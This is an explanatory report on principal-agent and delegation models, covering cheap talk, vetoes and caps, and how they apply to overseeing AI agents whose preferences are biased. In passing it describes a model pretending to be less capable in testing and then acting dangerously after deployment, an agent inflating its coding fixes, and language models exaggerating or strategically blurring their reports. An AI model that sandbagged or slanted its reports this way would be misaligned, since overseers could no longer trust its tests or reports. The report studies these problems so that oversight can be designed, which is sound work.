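# Overseeing a Better-Informed Agent with Biased Preferences: Principal-Agent Models and What They Imply for AI

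## The problem and the basic model

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who knows more about the matter and wants a somewhat different outcome. Patients rely on doctors in this way, as do clients on lawyers and regulators on the firms they regulate. Because the principal lacks the agent's knowledge, she cannot check whether the agent made the right choice, and she cannot easily do without the agent. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists have built formal models of how she can respond, and some of them now apply these models to AI systems.

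Suppose a client must decide what share of her savings to put into stocks. The right share depends on the markets, her taxes and her pension, which her financial adviser has studied and she has not. The adviser earns a commission on whatever she invests, so he wants her to invest somewhat more than is good for her. The client is the principal and the adviser is the agent. The right share is the *state*, θ, and the share she invests is the *action*, a. The *bias*, b, is the fixed difference between the action the agent wants and the action the principal wants in the same state. With a bias of 0.1, the adviser wants her to invest 0.5 of her savings when the right share is 0.4, and 0.8 when it is 0.7.

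The same problem arises when a developer asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs software by itself, to fix a flaw. The right fix might be one line or a rewrite of the whole component, and only the agent has read the code. Suppose training slightly rewarded the agent for larger changes, perhaps because the graders mistook size for thoroughness. Its fixes are then too large by about the same amount in easy and hard cases. The state is the size of the fix the flaw calls for, the action is the size of the actual fix, and the bias is the excess.

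The principal's *loss* is the expected squared distance between the action taken and her ideal. Squaring gives large misses disproportionate weight, so a miss of 0.2 counts four times as much as a miss of 0.1.

The model draws on two closely related lines of work. The first is Bengt Holmström's work on delegation, in which the principal sets the permissible decisions and the agent chooses among them. It began in 1977 with *On Decentralization, Incentives and Control* and his Stanford dissertation, continued with *On The Theory of Delegation* in 1980, and reached its published form in 1984. The second is *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), in which the agent only talks and the principal decides. Crawford and Sobel cite Holmström's delegation paper.

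More than forty years later, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, model AI oversight in the same way. Their human wants the action to match the state, and their AI system wants it to match the state plus b. The state might be a disease and the action a treatment, or the state a software flaw and the action a patch. They chose this set-up, which they call "certainly oversimplified", because it captures that the right action depends on circumstances and that some wrong actions are worse than others. Whether AI systems have preferences stable enough for a single number b to describe them is a separate dispute.

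### The running example and its two benchmarks

The state θ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The principal knows only this distribution, while the agent sees θ exactly. If the action is a, the principal's loss is (a − θ)² and the agent's is (a − θ − b)². The bias b is positive, so the agent always wants a higher action than the principal does. The action can be any number, including one above 1. For example, if the right share to invest is 0.95, an adviser with a bias of 0.1 who was free to choose would invest a share of 1.05, borrowing the extra money.

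Suppose the principal ignores the agent and decides alone. Any fixed action a gives her an expected loss of

(a − 1/2)² + 1/12.

The squared term is the loss from choosing an action away from the state's mean, and she can remove it by choosing a = 1/2. The 1/12 is the variance of the state, which remains whatever fixed action she chooses. Her expected loss from deciding alone is therefore 1/12, or about 0.083.

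Now suppose she gives the agent full discretion, meaning that it may take any action. It will choose θ + b in every state. This action adjusts fully to the state but is always too high by b, so her loss is b².

Full discretion beats deciding alone when b² is less than 1/12, that is, when b is below 1/√12, or about 0.289.

| Bias b | Loss under full discretion | Loss when deciding alone | Better for the principal |
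|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.083 | Full discretion |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.083 | Full discretion |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.083 | Full discretion |
| 0.289 | 0.083 | 0.083 | Equal |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.083 | Deciding alone |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.083 | Deciding alone |

The threshold allows a surprisingly large bias. An agent that always overshoots by a known 0.25, a quarter of the whole range, is still better than no agent, because the principal's typical error when she guesses is 0.289, the standard deviation of the state.

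The threshold therefore shrinks as the principal learns more. If she already knows that θ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, deciding alone loses only about 0.0033, and the agent is worth using only if its bias is below 0.058. An agent with b = 0.1 would help an uninformed principal but would leave this one worse off than if she decided alone.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove a related result about AI. They distinguish willingness to delegate any decision from willingness to delegate decisions of a particular kind. The first requires near-perfect alignment of values, whereas the second can make sense even when the agent's values differ a good deal from the principal's. The running example illustrates why. For any positive bias, however small, there is some decision about which the principal already knows enough to do better alone,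 so a principal should not delegate every decision to a biased agent. But it can still make sense to delegate to a badly biased agent on the questions the principal knows least about.

The agent loses nothing under full discretion and 1/12 + b² when the principal decides alone. Every agent, biased or not, therefore prefers to make the decision itself, so the principal learns nothing about an agent's bias when it asks for discretion.

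### A constant bias as a private gain

A bias of this kind sounds like a disagreement about what is right. Expanding the agent's payoff, which is its loss with a minus sign, shows that it amounts to something more familiar:

−(a − θ − b)² = −(a − θ)² + 2ba − (2bθ + b²).

The first term on the right is the principal's own payoff. The second is a private gain of 2b for every unit of action. The bracket at the end contains no a, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. An agent with a constant bias therefore behaves exactly like one that fully shares the principal's goal and also collects a commission of 2b per unit.

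With b = 0.1, the commission is 0.2 per unit. Raising the action by 0.01 above the ideal earns the adviser 0.002, while his concern for the client subtracts only 0.0001 from his payoff, so he goes further. Each further step earns the same commission but does more harm than the last, and he stops when the action is exactly 0.1 too high, where the marginal commission equals the marginal harm. Even an adviser who cares a great deal about his client overshoots a little if he earns anything extra by doing so, because the first small step away from the ideal barely harms her. The agent doesn't have to be hostile or indifferent to the principal for this to happen.

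For AI systems, this reading is often the more natural one. Designers usually train a system on a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what they want but omits part of it. If the proxy tracks the quality of a repair and adds a small premium for each extra line of code, the result is a constant bias. The identity also implies that a charge of 2b per unit would cancel the commission. This flat charge works only because b is the same in every state. If the bias were larger for serious flaws than for trivial ones, the private gain per unit would vary with θ, and a flat charge would no longer cancel it.

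### What the principal may not know

In the running example, the state θ is the only thing the principal doesn't know. She knows the agent's bias, and she knows that the agent sees θ perfectly and can carry out any action. Real principals seldom know this much. Herrmann and colleagues criticize the classic models on this point, calling the assumption of a known bias "unrealistic for AI systems".

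If the principal doesn't know the agent's bias, giving the agent full discretion leads to a larger expected loss than if the bias were known to equal its average. Suppose the agent is equally likely to have a bias of 0 or 0.4. The average is 0.2, and a known bias of 0.2 would lead to a loss of 0.04. But the principal loses nothing in one case and 0.16 in the other, so the expected loss is 0.08. That is twice as large, and only slightly smaller than the loss from deciding alone.

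An agent may also lack the ability to carry out the action that the state calls for, or to find out what the state is. Bergemann and colleagues include both abilities in the agent's *type*, which is everything the agent privately knows about itself: its preferences, the actions open to it and the quality of its information. Poor information weakens the case for delegation. If the agent's evidence removes only half the variance of the state, the other half, 1/24, stays in the loss whatever the agent does. Full discretion then beats having the principal decide alone only if the bias is below about 0.204.

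Herrmann and colleagues similarly distinguish between accuracy, alignment of values and what they call reach, which covers the options an agent has that the principal lacks. They add a complication that the running example leaves out. A more capable agent may also face different problems, such as high-stakes automated negotiations that no human would have entered. The principal is then comparing her own choices on one set of problems with the agent's choices on another, and she can be worse off delegating even to an excellent decision-maker if its presence leads to worse problems.

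These gaps in knowledge call for different remedies. A developer can learn about the state by reading the code, and about the coding agent's bias and ability by testing it on flaws with known solutions. Those tests don't teach her anything about the current flaw. The gaps are also easy to confuse, because a single oversized repair might come from an agent that prefers large repairs or from one that misread the code.

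### Hidden effort, the textbook problem

Most textbook treatments of principals and agents focus on hidden effort, where a worker may slack when nobody is looking. Holmström's 1977 dissertation covered both that problem and the one in this report, and Holmström (1979), a standard source on hidden effort, draws partly on one of its chapters. His Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), sets out the basic hidden-effort model. The agent chooses a level of effort e, and the result is x = e + ε, where ε is luck or measurement error. The principal sees only x and pays the agent a wage s(x). Effort costs the agent c(e), so without some reward for results he does too little.

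In that model the principal knows the agent's preferences completely and can forecast how hard he will work under any contract. Her problem is that tying his pay to results exposes him to luck, and because he dislikes risk, she must compensate him for bearing it. If he didn't mind risk, she could rent him the whole business for a fixed fee and let him keep everything it earned, which would solve the problem.

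The running example has no cost of effort, no luck and no wage. The principal may see the action but can't tell whether it was the right one. A lawyer who skims the file has an effort problem, but one who studies every page and then steers the client towards a trial because he enjoys trials has a bias, which paying him to study harder would not fix. The two problems can be hard to tell apart. Holmström warns against taking "effort" literally, and a coding agent that skips tedious checks resembles a slacking worker even though it never gets tired. But the bias model is a better fit for an agent that works hard at slightly the wrong goal.

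### Equilibrium, incentive compatibility and commitment

Three terms from game theory recur in all of these models. An *equilibrium* is a pair of plans, one for each party, where neither party would gain by changing only its own plan. Suppose the client asks her adviser for the right share and takes his answer at face value. He will add 0.1. Once she knows this, she will subtract 0.1 from his answer, and he will then add 0.2. Neither situation is an equilibrium, because in each one a party would gain by changing its plan. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the adviser gives vague advice that names only a range.

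A rule is *incentive compatible* if every type of agent does best by reporting truthfully and doing as asked. "Tell me the right share and I will invest exactly that" is not incentive compatible, since the adviser who sees 0.4 will say 0.5. "Tell me the right share and I will invest that plus 0.1" is, because an honest answer gets him the investment he wants. This second rule leads to the same investments as full discretion and the same loss of 0.01.

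That last example illustrates a general result, the *revelation principle*: whatever a principal can achieve in the equilibrium of some rule, she can also achieve with a rule under which the agent does best by being honest. Theorists can therefore limit their search to rules of that kind. Bergemann and colleagues prove a version for AI agents, which act as well as report. Their rules must make honesty and obedience together the agent's best choice, because an agent might combine two deviations, for instance by pretending to be less capable during a test and then taking a dangerous action after deployment.

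But the incentive compatible rule requires the client to invest the 0.5 she promised after hearing an honest report of 0.4, when she would rather invest 0.4. If the adviser expects her to invest 0.4 instead, he has no reason to be honest and the rule fails. She needs *commitment*, the ability to fix a rule in advance and keep to it when she would later prefer not to. Full discretion also requires commitment, because a client who knows her adviser's bias and sees him choose 0.5 can work out that the right share is 0.4 and will be tempted to overrule him.

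The two founding models differ mainly in how much the principal can commit. Crawford and Sobel's principal cannot commit at all, so she hears the agent's advice and then does what seems best to her. In the delegation models, she can commit to a set of actions the agent may take. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008), for example, studies a principal who can commit to such a set but not to payments that depend on the agent's action.

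AI developers have made some commitment of this sort. Several leading companies publish safety frameworks that tie a model's release to its results in safety tests, and Bergemann and colleagues treat these frameworks as public commitments that make permissions depend on test scores. But a company can rewrite its own framework. If a model's behaviour in testing depends on how the company will respond to the results, the rule that matters is the one the company will actually follow once it has them.

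## Choosing between advice, a veto and handing over the decision

A principal who cannot commit to a rule can ask the agent for advice and then do whatever seems best to her. Economists call such advice *cheap talk* because giving it doesn't directly affect the agent's payoff, she can't verify it, and it commits neither of them to anything. Crawford and Sobel worked out how much information it can convey, and their result shows what she loses by taking advice from a biased agent instead of letting it decide.

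### Why precise advice breaks down

If a client takes exact figures at face value, an adviser who wants her to invest more will exaggerate them. Exact figures let him raise her investment in small steps, so some exaggeration always brings it closer to the level he wants. He is credible only when even the smallest exaggeration he can make would push her investment further than he wants.

In the running example, any two different investments that the adviser's messages lead to must be at least 2b, or 0.2, apart. Suppose two of his messages led her to invest 0.40 and 0.45. She invests 0.40 after the first message because that is the average of the states in which he sends it, so he must send it in some state at or above 0.40. But in that state he wants her to invest at least 0.50, so he would send the second message instead, because 0.45 is closer to what he wants. The same argument rules out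 any gap smaller than 0.2. Her investments all lie between 0 and 1, so there can be only a few of them, and the adviser can only tell her which of a few intervals the right share lies in.

### Finding the intervals

Take b = 0.1 and two messages, "low" and "high", with a cut between them at t. After "low" the client invests t/2, the middle of the lower interval. After "high" she invests (1 + t)/2. When the right share is exactly t, the adviser must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise he would misreport on one side of the cut. He wants t + 0.1, so that must be the midpoint of her two investments:

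t + 0.1 = ½ [t/2 + (1 + t)/2] = t/2 + 1/4.

This gives t = 0.3. She invests 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". An adviser who sees 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both investments. He prefers to say "low" if he sees 0.29 and "high" if he sees 0.31.

A cut at 0.5 would fail because the adviser would sometimes lie. The client would invest 0.25 after hearing "low" and 0.75 after hearing "high". An adviser who saw 0.45 would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so he would say "high" when the truth was "low". The upper interval has to be wide enough that a false "high" would push the investment too far above the amount he wants, so that he prefers to say "low".

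Within an interval of length ℓ, her expected squared error is ℓ²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability ℓ. Each interval therefore adds ℓ³/12 to her loss, and the total is

(0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 ≈ 0.0308.

With more intervals, the same condition holds at every cut. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare shows simply what it requires. If the interval below a cut has length ℓ and the one above has length ℓ′, her investments lie ℓ/2 below the cut and ℓ′/2 above it, so their midpoint is (ℓ′ − ℓ)/4 above the cut. The adviser's ideal, which is b above the cut, must equal this midpoint, so ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b. Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, so advice gets vaguer in the direction of the bias.

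These growing lengths limit how many intervals fit. With N intervals, the increases alone add up to 2N(N − 1)b, which must be less than 1, the length of the range. A bias of 0.01 therefore allows at most seven intervals, and a bias of 0.05 allows at most three, with lengths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. Once b reaches 1/4, not even two intervals fit, so advice conveys no information.

Adding up the cubed lengths gives the client's loss for any bias:

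1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what she would lose if the N intervals had equal lengths. The second is the extra loss from the unequal lengths needed to keep the adviser honest.

This vagueness hurts the adviser too. The client invests the average state in each interval, so her average investment is 0.5 and his bias doesn't raise it. His loss is hers plus b², or 0.0408 when b = 0.1, compared with 0.0933 if she ignored him completely. Crawford and Sobel show that, before the adviser learns the state, both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals.

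The client and the adviser may not end up in the most informative equilibrium, however. If the client expects the adviser's words to be meaningless, she ignores them, and he has no reason to choose them carefully. This "babbling" equilibrium exists at every level of bias. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) counts it as a practical drawback of advice, since handing over the decision carries no such risk. All the figures below are for the most informative equilibrium.

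### Advice against full discretion

Under full discretion the client simply loses b².

| Bias b | Intervals | Loss with advice | Loss under full discretion | Better for the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | Full discretion |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.01 | Full discretion |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.04 | Full discretion |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.09 | Deciding alone |

Whatever the bias, this client never does best by asking for advice and then making the decision herself. Whenever advice conveys any information, full discretion is better. The loss from full discretion is b², while the loss from advice with two intervals is 1/48 + b², and with more intervals the multiplier on b² is larger. Between a bias of 1/4 and 0.289, advice is useless, but full discretion still beats guessing. Above 0.289, she should decide alone.

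Advice does worst relative to full discretion with the agents a principal would trust most, those with a small bias b. When b is small, the loss from advice is roughly b/3, while the loss from full discretion is b². With b = 0.01, the losses are about 0.0033 and 0.0001, a factor of 33. Even a tiny bias makes the adviser's messages coarse, but it shifts his own decisions only slightly.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a principal does better to hand control to a better-informed agent than to rely on its advice, as long as the conflict is not too large relative to her uncertainty. For the client who already knows that the right share is between 0.4 and 0.6, advice is uninformative once the bias reaches 0.05, while handing over remains worthwhile until the bias reaches about 0.058.

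A neutral mediator, who hears the adviser and then recommends an action to the client, improves only a little on plain advice. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) compares the two. Goltsman and colleagues showed in 2009 that the client still loses b(1 − b)/3 with the best-designed mediator, for biases up to 1/2. At b = 0.1 that is 0.03, barely below the 0.0308 from plain advice. A mediator is more useful when the adviser is badly biased. At b = 0.3 the loss is 0.07, which is lower than under either full discretion or deciding alone.

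A modest amount of commitment can help more. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, study a principal who can rule out some actions in advance but remains free to choose among the rest after hearing the advice. Their example is a university that must either grant a lecturer tenure or let the person go, with no third option, after hearing from a department that wants to keep its own people. In the running example with b = 0.2, suppose the client restricts herself to investing either 0.29 or 0.71. The adviser will then honestly report whether the right share is above or below 0.3. After hearing "low" she would like to invest 0.15, but 0.29 is the closer of her two options, so she takes it. Her loss is 0.0392, compared with 0.0608 from plain advice and 0.04 from full discretion. (A client with full commitment can instead let the adviser choose and cap his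 choice.)

### Keeping a veto

Dessein found that keeping a veto over the agent's proposals typically leaves the principal worse off than handing over the decision outright, unless their conflict of interest is extreme. This holds even though a veto seems to let her block bad proposals with no downside.

Suppose the adviser proposes a share and the client either accepts it or falls back on 0.5, her best guess. His bias is 0.1. If he always proposed θ + 0.1, she could work out θ from the proposal, and she would reject it whenever 0.5 was closer to θ. That happens for every θ between 0.4 and 0.6, so she would reject all proposals between 0.5 and 0.7.

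Suppose an adviser sees 0.55 and wants 0.65. He knows she would reject that, so he proposes 0.7 and lets her think the right share is 0.6. This is the same kind of exaggeration that spoiled his advice, and once she expects it, she can't trust a proposal of 0.7 either.

In one equilibrium of this game, the client accepts no proposal between 0.5 and 0.9. When the right share is between 0.4 and 0.6, she ends up at 0.5. When it is between 0.6 and 0.8, the adviser proposes 0.9, and she accepts because the right share averages 0.7 in that range, which is as close to 0.9 as to 0.5. For any other right share θ, he gets θ + 0.1. Her loss is 0.0153, half of what she would lose with advice but about 50 percent more than under full discretion. Compared with full discretion, the veto reduces her loss slightly when the right share is near 0.5, but increases it by more when the right share is 0.65 and she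 ends up investing 0.9. The game has other equilibria, some of them better for her, so her loss depends on which one the two parties reach.

The veto becomes worth having when the bias is extreme. At b = 0.3, the client loses 0.09 by giving the agent full discretion, but a client with a veto can always reject everything and lose 0.083.

Marino's *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* challenges Dessein's conclusion. In his model, some projects should not go ahead, and the prospect of a veto leads the agent to drop low-quality projects he would otherwise carry out. If such projects are common enough, the veto beats delegation at any feasible level of conflict. The running example has no such projects, because every state calls for some action and the agent only gets its size wrong. Dessein's case fits a coding agent that makes necessary repairs slightly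 too large, but Marino's is closer if the agent also submits many changes nobody needs.

How well a veto works also depends on the fallback, which is what happens when the principal uses the veto. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) cites 2008 work by Mylovanov showing that she can achieve an optimal outcome with a veto if she chooses the fallback carefully in advance. The trouble in the example arises partly because the fallback of 0.5 is attractive enough that she is often tempted to veto.

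### Yes-or-no decisions

The case for handing over the decision depends on the principal being able to adjust the agent's recommendation. A client advised to invest 0.5 can invest 0.4 instead, but a developer who can only merge or reject a patch cannot adjust it, which makes the advice she gets more useful.

Garfagnini and colleagues model a principal who must accept or reject a project that is either good or bad. The agent sees imperfect evidence and receives an extra private payoff when a good project goes ahead. Suppose 40 percent of projects are good, a good one earns the principal 1, and a bad one costs her 1. The agent's evidence is a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the project is more likely to be good.

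Under the assumed score distribution, the principal would accept projects scoring at least 0.6 if she could see the scores. An agent with an extra payoff of 0.5 recommends every project scoring at least 0.5. The principal would prefer to reject those scoring between 0.5 and 0.6, but she sees only his recommendation. Two thirds of the projects he recommends are good, so she always follows his advice. She earns an average of 0.15 per project, the same as if she let him decide, compared with 0.16 if she saw the scores. Without the agent, she would reject every project and earn nothing.

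She would follow his advice until his extra payoff reached 5, five times what a good project is worth to her. Beyond that, she would ignore him and reject every project, whereas delegation would leave her with a loss. In this model, advice is therefore as good for her as delegation when it is informative and better when it is not. In *Optimally Biased Expertise*, too, delegation and advice can lead to the same result when the options are separate, but not when the principal can adjust her action by any amount.

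Advice does better still if the principal has evidence of her own, and Garfagnini and colleagues show that it is then strictly better than delegation. She can get the same result as handing over the decision only when her evidence is inconclusive by asking for a recommendation and following it only in those cases. A more detailed conversation also lets her combine the agent's evidence with her own more precisely.

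### When lying is costly

Cheap talk is an extreme assumption. An auditor may penalize a false report, faking the supporting evidence takes work, and many people dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a penalty for lying that grows with the distance between the agent's claim and the truth.

The agent still exaggerates, but now by a predictable amount, so in low states the principal can work out the exact state from his claim. He keeps exaggerating because she would discount an honest claim too and conclude that the state was lower than it is. In high states he runs out of larger claims to make, so he uses the same top claims for the highest states and she can't tell those states apart.

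In the running example, suppose a lie lowers the adviser's payoff by k times its squared size. His exaggeration starts at zero in the lowest state and rises towards b/k, where the penalty for exaggerating slightly more would equal the gain. With b = 0.1 and k = 2, he overstates the right share by less than 0.05 in the states that she can work out. In all states above about 0.93, he makes the top claim of 1, so he overstates by about 0.07 at the bottom of that group. A higher k reduces his exaggeration and shrinks the group of high states that she can't tell apart.

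This can reverse Dessein's ranking. Kartik finds that once lying is costly enough in this example, communication can beat full discretion however large the conflict. An extremely biased adviser would make very bad decisions but might still give informative reports. Whether this applies to a coding agent depends on what its report contains. The agent can freely write any summary it likes, but the results of tests that the developer can rerun are much harder to fake.

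### Experiments on advice and delegation

In experiments, people tend to reveal more than cheap-talk theory predicts. Cai and Wang tested Crawford and Sobel's model in a laboratory in 2006. Subjects passed on less information as their interests diverged, as the model predicts, but still more than in its most informative equilibrium. Other experimenters have found the same, and Kartik cites this result as consistent with costs of lying.

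*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports an experiment on the choice between advice and delegation, run in Amsterdam in two waves of 230 and 236 participants. A manager had to pick one of three projects, but only the worker knew which of four states had occurred. In three states, both preferred the same project. In the fourth, the manager's best project paid her 120 points and the worker 10, the worker's best project paid the worker 120 and her 10, and a compromise paid each of them 80. The manager could either hear a message from the worker and decide herself, or let the worker choose from whichever projects she permitted.

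The experimenters set the probability that interests were aligned at 75, 60 or 40 percent. The payoffs imply that a manager who delegates should permit all three projects at 75 percent, two at 60 percent and one at 40 percent. When the experimenters required managers to delegate, 66, 64 and 42 percent of them made these choices, respectively. At 40 percent alignment, most of the managers who didn't make the best choice gave the worker too much freedom.

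When managers could choose between listening to workers and delegating to them, how closely their interests aligned had no clear effect on the choice, and many managers kept the decision. Keeping it was often reasonable, because workers' messages carried more information than the simplest equilibria predict. Workers almost always told the truth when interests coincided and distorted their messages mainly when interests conflicted. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a modest number of credulous managers could sustain this pattern, because they give even calculating workers a reason to keep their messages meaningful.

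Managers can also be reluctant to delegate when theory favours delegation. Lai and Lim (2012) compared a game in which managers should listen to advice with one in which they should delegate. Behaviour largely followed the predictions, but many managers in the second game still kept control. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) studied a different trade-off, in which the worker must first make an effort to become informed. In such settings, a manager who keeps authority weakens the worker's incentive to learn. Advice and delegation are then both worth less than they would be with an agent who already knows the state.

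In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight language models in the adviser's position in the game from the running example. They collected 39,569 messages at biases from 0 to 0.12. Each model saw the state, its bias and the payoff rule, and then sent a short message. The models announced the state plus their bias (θ + b) rather than a vague interval. At b = 0.01, 99.5 percent of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference. A principal who knows the bias can subtract it from such a report and recover the state exactly.

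This is much better for the principal than the theory predicts, but the experiment gave the models no reason to be vague. The receiver was a statistical program that learned what each model's messages meant, so exaggeration gained the models nothing and vagueness would have left them worse off. Some of them could also be strategic when prompted. When told how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four almost never did. No one has tested whether such models would use that ability when it benefited them. A principal also needs to know the bias in order to subtract it from what the agent reports.

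### Accuracy, alignment and reach

In Dessein's model, the principal knows the agent's bias and faces one kind of decision. Herrmann and colleagues drop both assumptions when they weigh an AI system's accuracy, alignment and reach.

Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that when an agent shares the principal's values and may differ only in its beliefs, she should be willing to let it make any decision if and only if she "totally trusts" it. This means that for every quantity X and every threshold t, if she learns that the agent expects X to be at least t, she must expect the same. Herrmann and colleagues also let the values differ, which makes the condition stricter. On learning what the agent believes and wants, she must come to agree with how it ranks every pair of options. An agent with any constant bias fails this test.

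Trusting an agent with one kind of decision requires far less. Suppose the principal thinks rain is as likely as not, and someone will offer her a bet on it at a price she doesn't yet know. The agent always knows whether it will rain but is underconfident, so it reports a 60 percent chance when rain is certain and 40 percent when rain is impossible. If the bet costs 0.90 and pays 1, the agent will decline it even when rain is certain, while a principal who knew its estimate would accept. Whatever the price, she still does at least as well by letting the agent decide as by deciding without its estimate, because it never takes a losing bet that she would have declined.

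In another of their examples, Bob's bias outweighs his informational advantage. A box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it or leave it. Deciding alone, she always opens it and earns 2 on average. Bob can first look into another box and rule out one of the three amounts. If he shared her values, she would earn about 2.33 by letting him decide. But Bob values every payoff at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens the box when she would leave it closed and sometimes leaves it closed when she would open it. This lowers her average by about 0.42, to 1.92, which is more than the 0.33 his information would add, so she should decide for herself.

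Delegating can still be worthwhile if the agent has options the principal lacks. In a third example, Alice can choose among three kinds of box and earns 0.67 on average. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can also open two better kinds, which raises the average to 1.9. Alice would gain from using him even if he kept 1 for himself each time. However, this calculation is only as accurate as her estimate of what Bob will encounter.

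### When a biased human must make the final decision

In many real systems the human is the biased agent. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) starts with the child-protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm gives each report of child maltreatment a risk score. If the score is high enough, the system orders an investigation automatically. Otherwise a social worker looks at the score and everything else known about the case, and decides whether to investigate. The social worker may know things the algorithm doesn't, but may also investigate too rarely, because investigations take effort.

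Suppose the agency wants an investigation whenever the probability of maltreatment is at least 30 percent, while the social worker orders one only when it is at least 50 percent. The algorithm puts a case at 45 percent. If the agency acts on that number alone, it investigates.

Whether the agency should let the social worker decide depends on how much he knows. Suppose his information will move the estimate to either 10 or 80 percent. He and the agency would agree on what to do in both cases, so letting him decide spares some families a needless investigation. But if his information will only move the estimate to 35 or 60 percent, the agency would want to investigate either way, while he would drop the case at 35 percent. Letting him decide could then only lead to a worse decision.

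Xu proves the general version for decisions between two options. Delegation strictly helps only if the human's information could lead him to either choice and the principal would agree with him in both cases. Unless his preferences match hers exactly or his evidence can settle the matter, giving him the final word always makes the decision worse in some cases. Better information doesn't reliably fix this, because a human who goes from knowing little to knowing a moderate amount can become more harmful if he now has grounds to depart from a choice that was right.

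A more accurate algorithm can also leave the principal worse off. A more precise score might lower the estimate for a case enough that even a serious warning sign no longer takes the social worker past his threshold. Xu shows that the principal sometimes does better with no algorithm than with the most accurate one available. She can sometimes do better still with an algorithm designed around the social worker's bias, which is as informative as possible about one outcome and deliberately less informative about the other.

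Xu applies the result to the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Xu interprets this to mean that the human must always decide. That is a strong reading, since a person can oversee a system by monitoring it or stepping in occasionally. The result does count against requiring a human decision in every case on the assumption that this can only help.

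Field evidence is consistent with the theory but does not confirm it. Jacobs and colleagues found in 2021 that algorithmic recommendations did not make clinicians more accurate at choosing antidepressants, and that clinicians were less accurate than the algorithm alone whether or not they saw its recommendations. Studies of American courts found that risk scores barely changed judges' decisions. Both findings could be due to biased preferences, or to clinicians or judges who want the right outcome but misjudge how much weight to give the algorithm. The remedies differ, because training might correct a misjudgement but would not change what someone wants. Xu leaves distinguishing the two explanations to future work.

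## Setting limits on what the agent may do

A principal who can commit to a rule in advance can let the agent choose from a limited set of actions, which is better for her than taking advice or granting full discretion. Economists call the choice of this set the *delegation problem*. As Amador and Bagwell (2013) explain in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, the problem arises where the principal cannot pay the agent for good choices. For example, the law may stop a regulator from paying the firm it regulates, and governments rarely pay each other for keeping to trade agreements.

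### The best cap for a known bias

The adviser always wants the client to invest too much, so the client gains nothing by forbidding low shares. She needs only a cap, c. The adviser invests θ + b when that is below c, and c otherwise, so the cap binds in every state above c − b.

Take a state that lies x above the point where the cap starts to bind. The cap lowers the investment by x, so the error shrinks from b to b − x, and the squared error changes by x² − 2bx. If m is the fraction of states in which the cap binds, adding up these changes from x = 0 to x = m gives a total loss of

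b² − m²b + m³/3.

This is smallest when m = 2b. The cap should therefore bind in the top 2b of the states, which puts it at c = 1 − b, and the client's loss is

b² − (4/3)b³.

With b = 0.1 the cap is 0.9, and it binds only when the right share is above 0.8. If the right share is 0.85, the adviser would like to invest 0.95 but can invest only 0.9, which halves the error. If the right share is 0.9, the investment is exactly right. If it is 1, the client invests 0.1 too little with the cap and would have invested 0.1 too much without it. So this cap doesn't make her worse off in any state.

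A tighter cap can leave the client no better off than having no cap, or even worse off. A cap of 0.8 binds whenever the right share is above 0.7, and it holds the investment at 0.8 even when the right share is 1. The harm in the highest states exactly cancels the gain in the others, so her loss is 0.01, the same as with no cap. A cap of 0.7 raises her loss to 0.0153. Below the top of the range, the client can't lower the adviser's choice in one state without also holding it down in all the higher ones, where the right share is high.

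| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss under full discretion | Loss with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.01 | 0.0308 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0293 | 0.04 | 0.0608 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.09 | 0.0833 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0747 | 0.16 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.25 | 0.0833 |

The cap reduces the loss from full discretion by a fraction 4b/3, which is 13 percent at a bias of 0.1 and 40 percent at 0.3. It matters most for agents whom the principal would otherwise not use at all. Full discretion is worse than deciding alone once the bias passes 0.289, but delegation with a cap is better than deciding alone until the bias reaches 1/2. At that point the cap is 0.5 and the agent chooses it in every state, so the result is the same as if the principal decided alone.

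The best cap is also the client's best guess about the right share, given that the cap binds. With b = 0.1, the right shares above 0.8 average 0.9. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give the general condition. If k is the state at which the cap starts to bind, then

k + b = E[θ | θ ≥ k].

This makes the cap easy for the client to keep. When the adviser invests 0.9, she learns only that the right share is above 0.8, and she doesn't want to change his choice. She needs to commit in advance only to accepting his choices below the cap, because those reveal the right share and so tempt her to overrule him. She should also refuse requests for exceptions unless she can inspect the case, because an adviser would ask for one whenever the right share was above 0.8.

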